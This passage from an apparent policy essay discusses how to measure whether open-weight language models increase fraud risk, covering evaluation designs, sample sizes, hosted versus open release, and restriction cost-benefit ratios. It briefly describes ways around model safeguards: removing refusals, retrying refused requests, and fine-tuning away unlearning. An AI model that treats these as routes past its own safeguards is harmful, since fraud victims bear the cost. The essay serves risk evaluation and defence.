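The assessor then describes how much harm the threat already causes and which existing defences limit it. For false invoices, the FBI's figures for business email compromise give a rough measure of the harm, and the defences include mail filters, calls to suppliers and banks' checks on account names.

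In the fourth step, the assessor looks for evidence that a fraudster would steal more with the new model than with the tools he already has. In the fifth, the assessor judges how easily defenders could respond. A better-written invoice still gives the fraudster's account number, so a bank that checks the payee's name against the account would catch it as often as before. But if the model could open hundreds of accounts in plausible names, that check would fail and banks would need a new one. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions behind the answer, such as how many clicks lead to a payment.

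Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps. For spear phishing, they chose Hazell's study of emails to members of the UK Parliament. Hazell clearly specified the threat as a low-skilled criminal who plans the attack and has a model do the writing. But he didn't analyse how well email services already stop such messages or whether open-weight models help anyone get past them, and he didn't consider that such emails might already be cheap to write without AI.

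Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven studies. They stress that a study with gaps can still be correct, but it isn't enough to show that open-weight models increase the risk. Later experiments with human writers have filled some of the gaps for phishing, but none compared a new model with the best one criminals could already download.

### What criminals can already download

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A hosted model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so by this measure a criminal who can use only downloaded models is about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

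How far open-weight models lag depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a gap in hacking about twice as long as Raschka's. Neither measures fraud, where the gap could be smaller because even old models write good emails. The highest-scoring model also may not be the best at deceiving people. Assessors should therefore test several downloadable models with their refusals removed and use the most effective one as the baseline.

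OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so on this test the release added little to what people could already download. But the best models also came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a model can have a low marginal risk even when it is close to expert level.

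The main objection to using existing models as the baseline, raised in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), is that many small increases in marginal risk could add up to a large one, until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous model without noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects most strongly to a developer comparing each open-weight release with its own previous one, and calls this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

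Developers should compare a new model with those criminals can already download, because withholding it won't stop them if an equally good one is available. But this comparison hides how much help models have added over successive releases, so developers should also compare what fraudsters can do with the new model to what they can do with no language model at all. The second comparison is a poor guide to whether to release a particular model, but it could show banks and governments that they need stronger defences.

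### What a sound fraud evaluation would contain

No one appears to have published a complete design for a fraud evaluation, but many of the parts can be taken from proposals in other fields. The table shows one possible set of conditions for an experiment on people targeted by the messages.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| New model, refusals removed | How well the model can deceive |
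| Best downloadable model, refusals removed | What criminals already have |
| Developer's previous model, refusals removed | Change since the last release |
| Skilled person without a model | What an organised gang can hire |
| New model as released | How much the safeguards reduce the help |

The skilled person should write to each recipient separately and have the same information as the models. Otherwise the test would repeat the problem of comparing tailored emails with one shared email. Each writer, human or model, should choose the pretext, because a good pretext can matter more than good prose. The researchers should use the same sending addresses in every condition and report how many emails a working spam filter would have stopped.

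Click rates alone would not show a fall in costs, so the researchers should record the computing bill and any time people spend correcting the emails, and report the cost per click for each condition.

To find out whether the model helps beginners, researchers also need an experiment that puts them in the attacker's role. They could randomly assign beginners to use either the new model or the best downloadable one, and let both groups use a search engine. Based on their hacking trial, Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help could quickly lead to many more successful attacks. For fraud, those might include answering a suspicious bookkeeper or recruiting people with bank accounts, which a test of first emails would not cover.

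Evaluations should test conversation separately. Volunteers could chat for several weeks with the new model, the best downloadable model or a trained person, and their chat partner would eventually ask for part of a bonus the researchers had paid them. The trained people should have scripts and translation software, as workers in scam compounds do. A second group of trained people should also have the new model, because the compounds already use such tools to assist their workers.

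For the released version, the average refusal rate is less useful than the effort it takes to get a usable answer. If a model refuses 90% of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. On a hosted service, though, the developer may detect the fraudster from those ten requests. To test this, the developer could have testers open accounts and behave like fraudsters, without telling the staff who watch for abuse. It could then measure how many of these accounts the staff close, how quickly they close them, and how many legitimate accounts they close by mistake.

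The developer should decide what result would change its plans before seeing any data. A study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by Gupta and colleagues shows why. Experts sometimes judged a model's instructions to be as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift over public tools only for radiological weapons. Similarly, an expert might rate a model's phishing email highly even if it deceives no more people than last year's phishing emails did.

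Repeating every test after each small update would be wasteful. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint proposal by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, recommends retesting the affected parts after any material change, such as new training methods, new tools or a different form of release. For fraud, giving an existing model a telephone line might matter more than releasing a new version that writes slightly better.

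Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the marginal-risk framework, would prefer outsiders to run such tests. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they point out that a developer has little reason to build the most effective attack it can. If the attack works and the developer can't prevent it, the developer has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model criminals can use.

### How many people the experiment needs

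Suppose that the best downloadable model gets clicks from 10% of recipients and the new one from 12%. The number of people needed in each group to detect the difference is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a difference between 10% and 12% takes about 3,800 people per group, or more than 15,000 for four groups. Each group would need about 6,400 people for the 95% chance of detection that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

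| True rates | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |
| 0.10% and 0.12% | 430,000 |

The last row shows the result if researchers measured payments instead of clicks and only one click in a hundred led to a payment. The relative gain is still a fifth, but the experiment would need more than a hundred times as many people, so measuring payments directly would be impractical even without the ethical problems.

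An experiment with 15,000 people is feasible for email. Training companies already send simulated phishing to far more employees than that, although those employees have more practice at spotting it than most victims do. An experiment of that size isn't feasible for conversations that last for weeks, so developers will also need cheaper substitutes, such as simulated victims and models that grade messages.

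These substitutes need checking against people, because simulated victims may react differently from real ones. Researchers could test ten models on both people and simulated victims and see whether the rankings agree. If they do, the simulation could screen minor updates, and a large jump in its scores would be a reason to repeat the human experiment. Researchers would also need to repeat the comparison, since developers may start to train models in ways that raise the simulated score.

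### Why the same uplift can justify different releases

Suppose the experiment shows that the new model raises fraudsters' success by a fifth over the best downloadable model at the same cost. The criminals who would use it currently steal $100 million a year, and only their ability to deceive limits how much they steal. With free use of the new model, they could steal another $20 million a year.

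If the developer hosts the model, it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. If these measures stop half of the additional theft, the release adds $10 million a year in theft, compared with $20 million if the developer publishes the weights. In both cases, the release stops adding theft once criminals could download an equally good model from someone else.

The larger difference between hosted and open-weight models comes from misuse that the tests missed. Suppose that one month after release, a gang discovers that the model can run whole romance scams when connected to other software, and this adds $20 million a month to fraud losses. If the model is hosted, the host notices and blocks this use within a month. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the gang will keep using the old one.

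| Source of added losses | Equally good download available after | Hosted | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured uplift | 3 months | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Measured uplift | 2 years | $20 million | $40 million |
| Unforeseen use | 3 months | $20 million | $40 million |
| Unforeseen use | 2 years | $20 million | $460 million |

All these amounts are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the figures. When competitors are about to release an equally good model, publishing the weights mainly brings the harm forward by a few months. When the model is far ahead of anything criminals can download, an unforeseen use could do damage for years, and the developer could do almost nothing to stop it. A hosted release might therefore be reasonable where an open-weight release is not, even though both had the same result in the experiment.

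Tse and colleagues similarly argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, and that the most capable open-weight releases need the most testing. They also argue that the acceptable risk depends on how well a society can absorb the harm. A model that adds little to invoice fraud in Britain, where banks check account names, might add much more in a country where they don't. A host can restrict its service in that country, but anyone there can download public weights.

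The advantage of hosting depends on how well the monitoring works. If monitoring stopped only a tenth of the additional theft, the hosted model would add $18 million a year in theft, almost as much as the open-weight one. Narayanan and Kapoor note that reliable evidence about how well developers detect misuse is lacking because the companies disclose so little. The content filters in the romance-scam study failed, which is another reason for caution.

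### What restrictions cost ordinary users

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of the model. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to do that for individual restrictions. Their ratio compares the harm a restriction prevents with the value it destroys:

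ratio = (M ÷ U) × (h ÷ v) × (t ÷ f) × (a ÷ b)

There are M harmful uses, which do h dollars of damage each on average, and U honest uses, which are worth v dollars each on average. The restriction affects a share t of the harmful uses and f of the honest ones, and it removes a share a of the harm and b of the value in the uses it affects. The ratio of harm prevented to honest value lost is therefore (M × t × a × h) / (U × f × b × v). A ratio above 1 means the restriction prevents more harm than the value it removes, not counting the expense of running it.

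Suppose people ask a model for a million emails about payments, and fraudsters make 1,000 of the requests. Most fraudulent emails fail, so the average one causes $50 of losses, while the average honest one saves its writer 50 cents' worth of time. The fraudulent emails do $50,000 of harm, and the honest ones are worth about $500,000.

| Restriction | Fraudulent requests affected | Honest requests affected | Harm prevented | Value lost | Ratio |
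|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all emails about payments | 100% | 100% | $50,000 | $500,000 | 0.1 |
| Refuse emails that look suspicious | 20% | 10% | $10,000 | $50,000 | 0.2 |
| Check the identity of bulk users | 30% | 0.5% | $7,500 | $250 | 30 |

The identity check does best in this example because few honest people send payment emails in bulk, and those who do lose only a tenth of the value through the delay. It prevents only half of the harm it targets, because some fraudsters can pass it with stolen documents. If fraudsters blocked by the restrictions switch to a downloaded model that works five-sixths as well, each restriction prevents only a sixth as much harm. The harm prevented by the identity check would still be five times the value honest users lose, but refusing all payment emails would look even worse than before.

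Refusing to write suspicious emails works poorly because an honest email and a fraudulent one can have the same text. Anderljung and Hazell accept this and suggest offering advanced models only through a hosted service, recording suspicious requests, and investigating users who repeatedly produce text suited to phishing. Refusing requests that openly describe a crime is easier to justify because it hardly affects honest users.

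Monitoring reduces users' privacy and can flag honest people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10,000 of whom are fraudsters, and its software flags half of the fraudsters and one honest user in a thousand. It would flag 5,000 fraudsters and about 100,000 honest people. Closing all those accounts automatically would be indefensible, but reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 17,500 hours, which a large company can afford. Checking identity only for bulk use would avoid most of this burden, but it would miss a careful fraudster who sends one invoice a week or spreads the work over many accounts.

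Delaying a release keeps people from using the model, so it makes sense only if someone uses the time. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages between February and November, partly because it feared large-scale disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues recount that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that period, which could mean that the caution was unnecessary or that misuse was hard to see. Z.ai had a clearer purpose for its delay. According to Tse and colleagues, it let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If a model were unusually good at fraud, its developer could give banks and email providers the same early access.

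Permanently withholding the weights has different drawbacks. Hospitals and banks often can't send confidential data to an outside company, and researchers need the weights for some safety work. It also hinders fraud prevention, since a bank could run an open-weight model on its own machines to examine customers' messages without sharing them. If a model adds nothing to what criminals can already download, withholding its weights would have these drawbacks and no benefit.

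Intermediate release options are less secure than they look. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who accepted a licence, but the weights soon leaked. Safeguards trained into the weights can also be removed. Tse and colleagues report that further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge. They consider removing hazardous material from the training data more durable, but this would help little against fraud, because a model can learn to write a convincing fake invoice email from genuine ones.

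### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers can't make a model safe against phishing by changing the model, because "phishing emails are just regular emails". The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. They would rely mostly on defences at the point where criminals use the text, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

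If a government had to choose between better payment checks and stricter model refusals, the evidence favours payment checks for phishing emails and false invoices. A bank's check of the payee's name works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the invoice, and no restriction on models has been shown to achieve a result comparable to the fall in British payment fraud.

In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), O'Keefe argues that some defences belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement rather than ruling out either kind in advance. UK AISI's fraud tests offer him some support, because the help models gave depended heavily on their safeguards. However, a criminal who gets a refusal can turn to a model that complies.

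Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that hosting a model has an advantage. A company can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, and the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some criminals. They also acknowledge that defences outside the model place a large burden on the rest of society. For example, firms spend time phoning suppliers to confirm changes to their bank details.

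The case for restricting a model is stronger for long scams such as romance-baiting. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions make more sense when later defences work badly, as is the case here. When a bookkeeper pays a false invoice, she believes that the account belongs to her supplier, so a name check can expose the fraud. The same check may not help a widower who sends money to an investment platform, because he has no earlier account to compare it with and the name on the account may match exactly what the scammer told him. The weeks of conversation before he pays offer more chances to notice something wrong, and if the scammer uses a hosted model, much of that conversation passes through the host's servers.

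Publishing the weights doesn't entirely remove this opportunity to intervene. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from hosting companies, which can see which model a customer is using. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This rule would cover a lone fraudster who rents Kimi K3.1 Pro by the hour, but not a gang that runs the model on its own machines. In the gang's case, the victim's bank may be the first outsider able to intervene.
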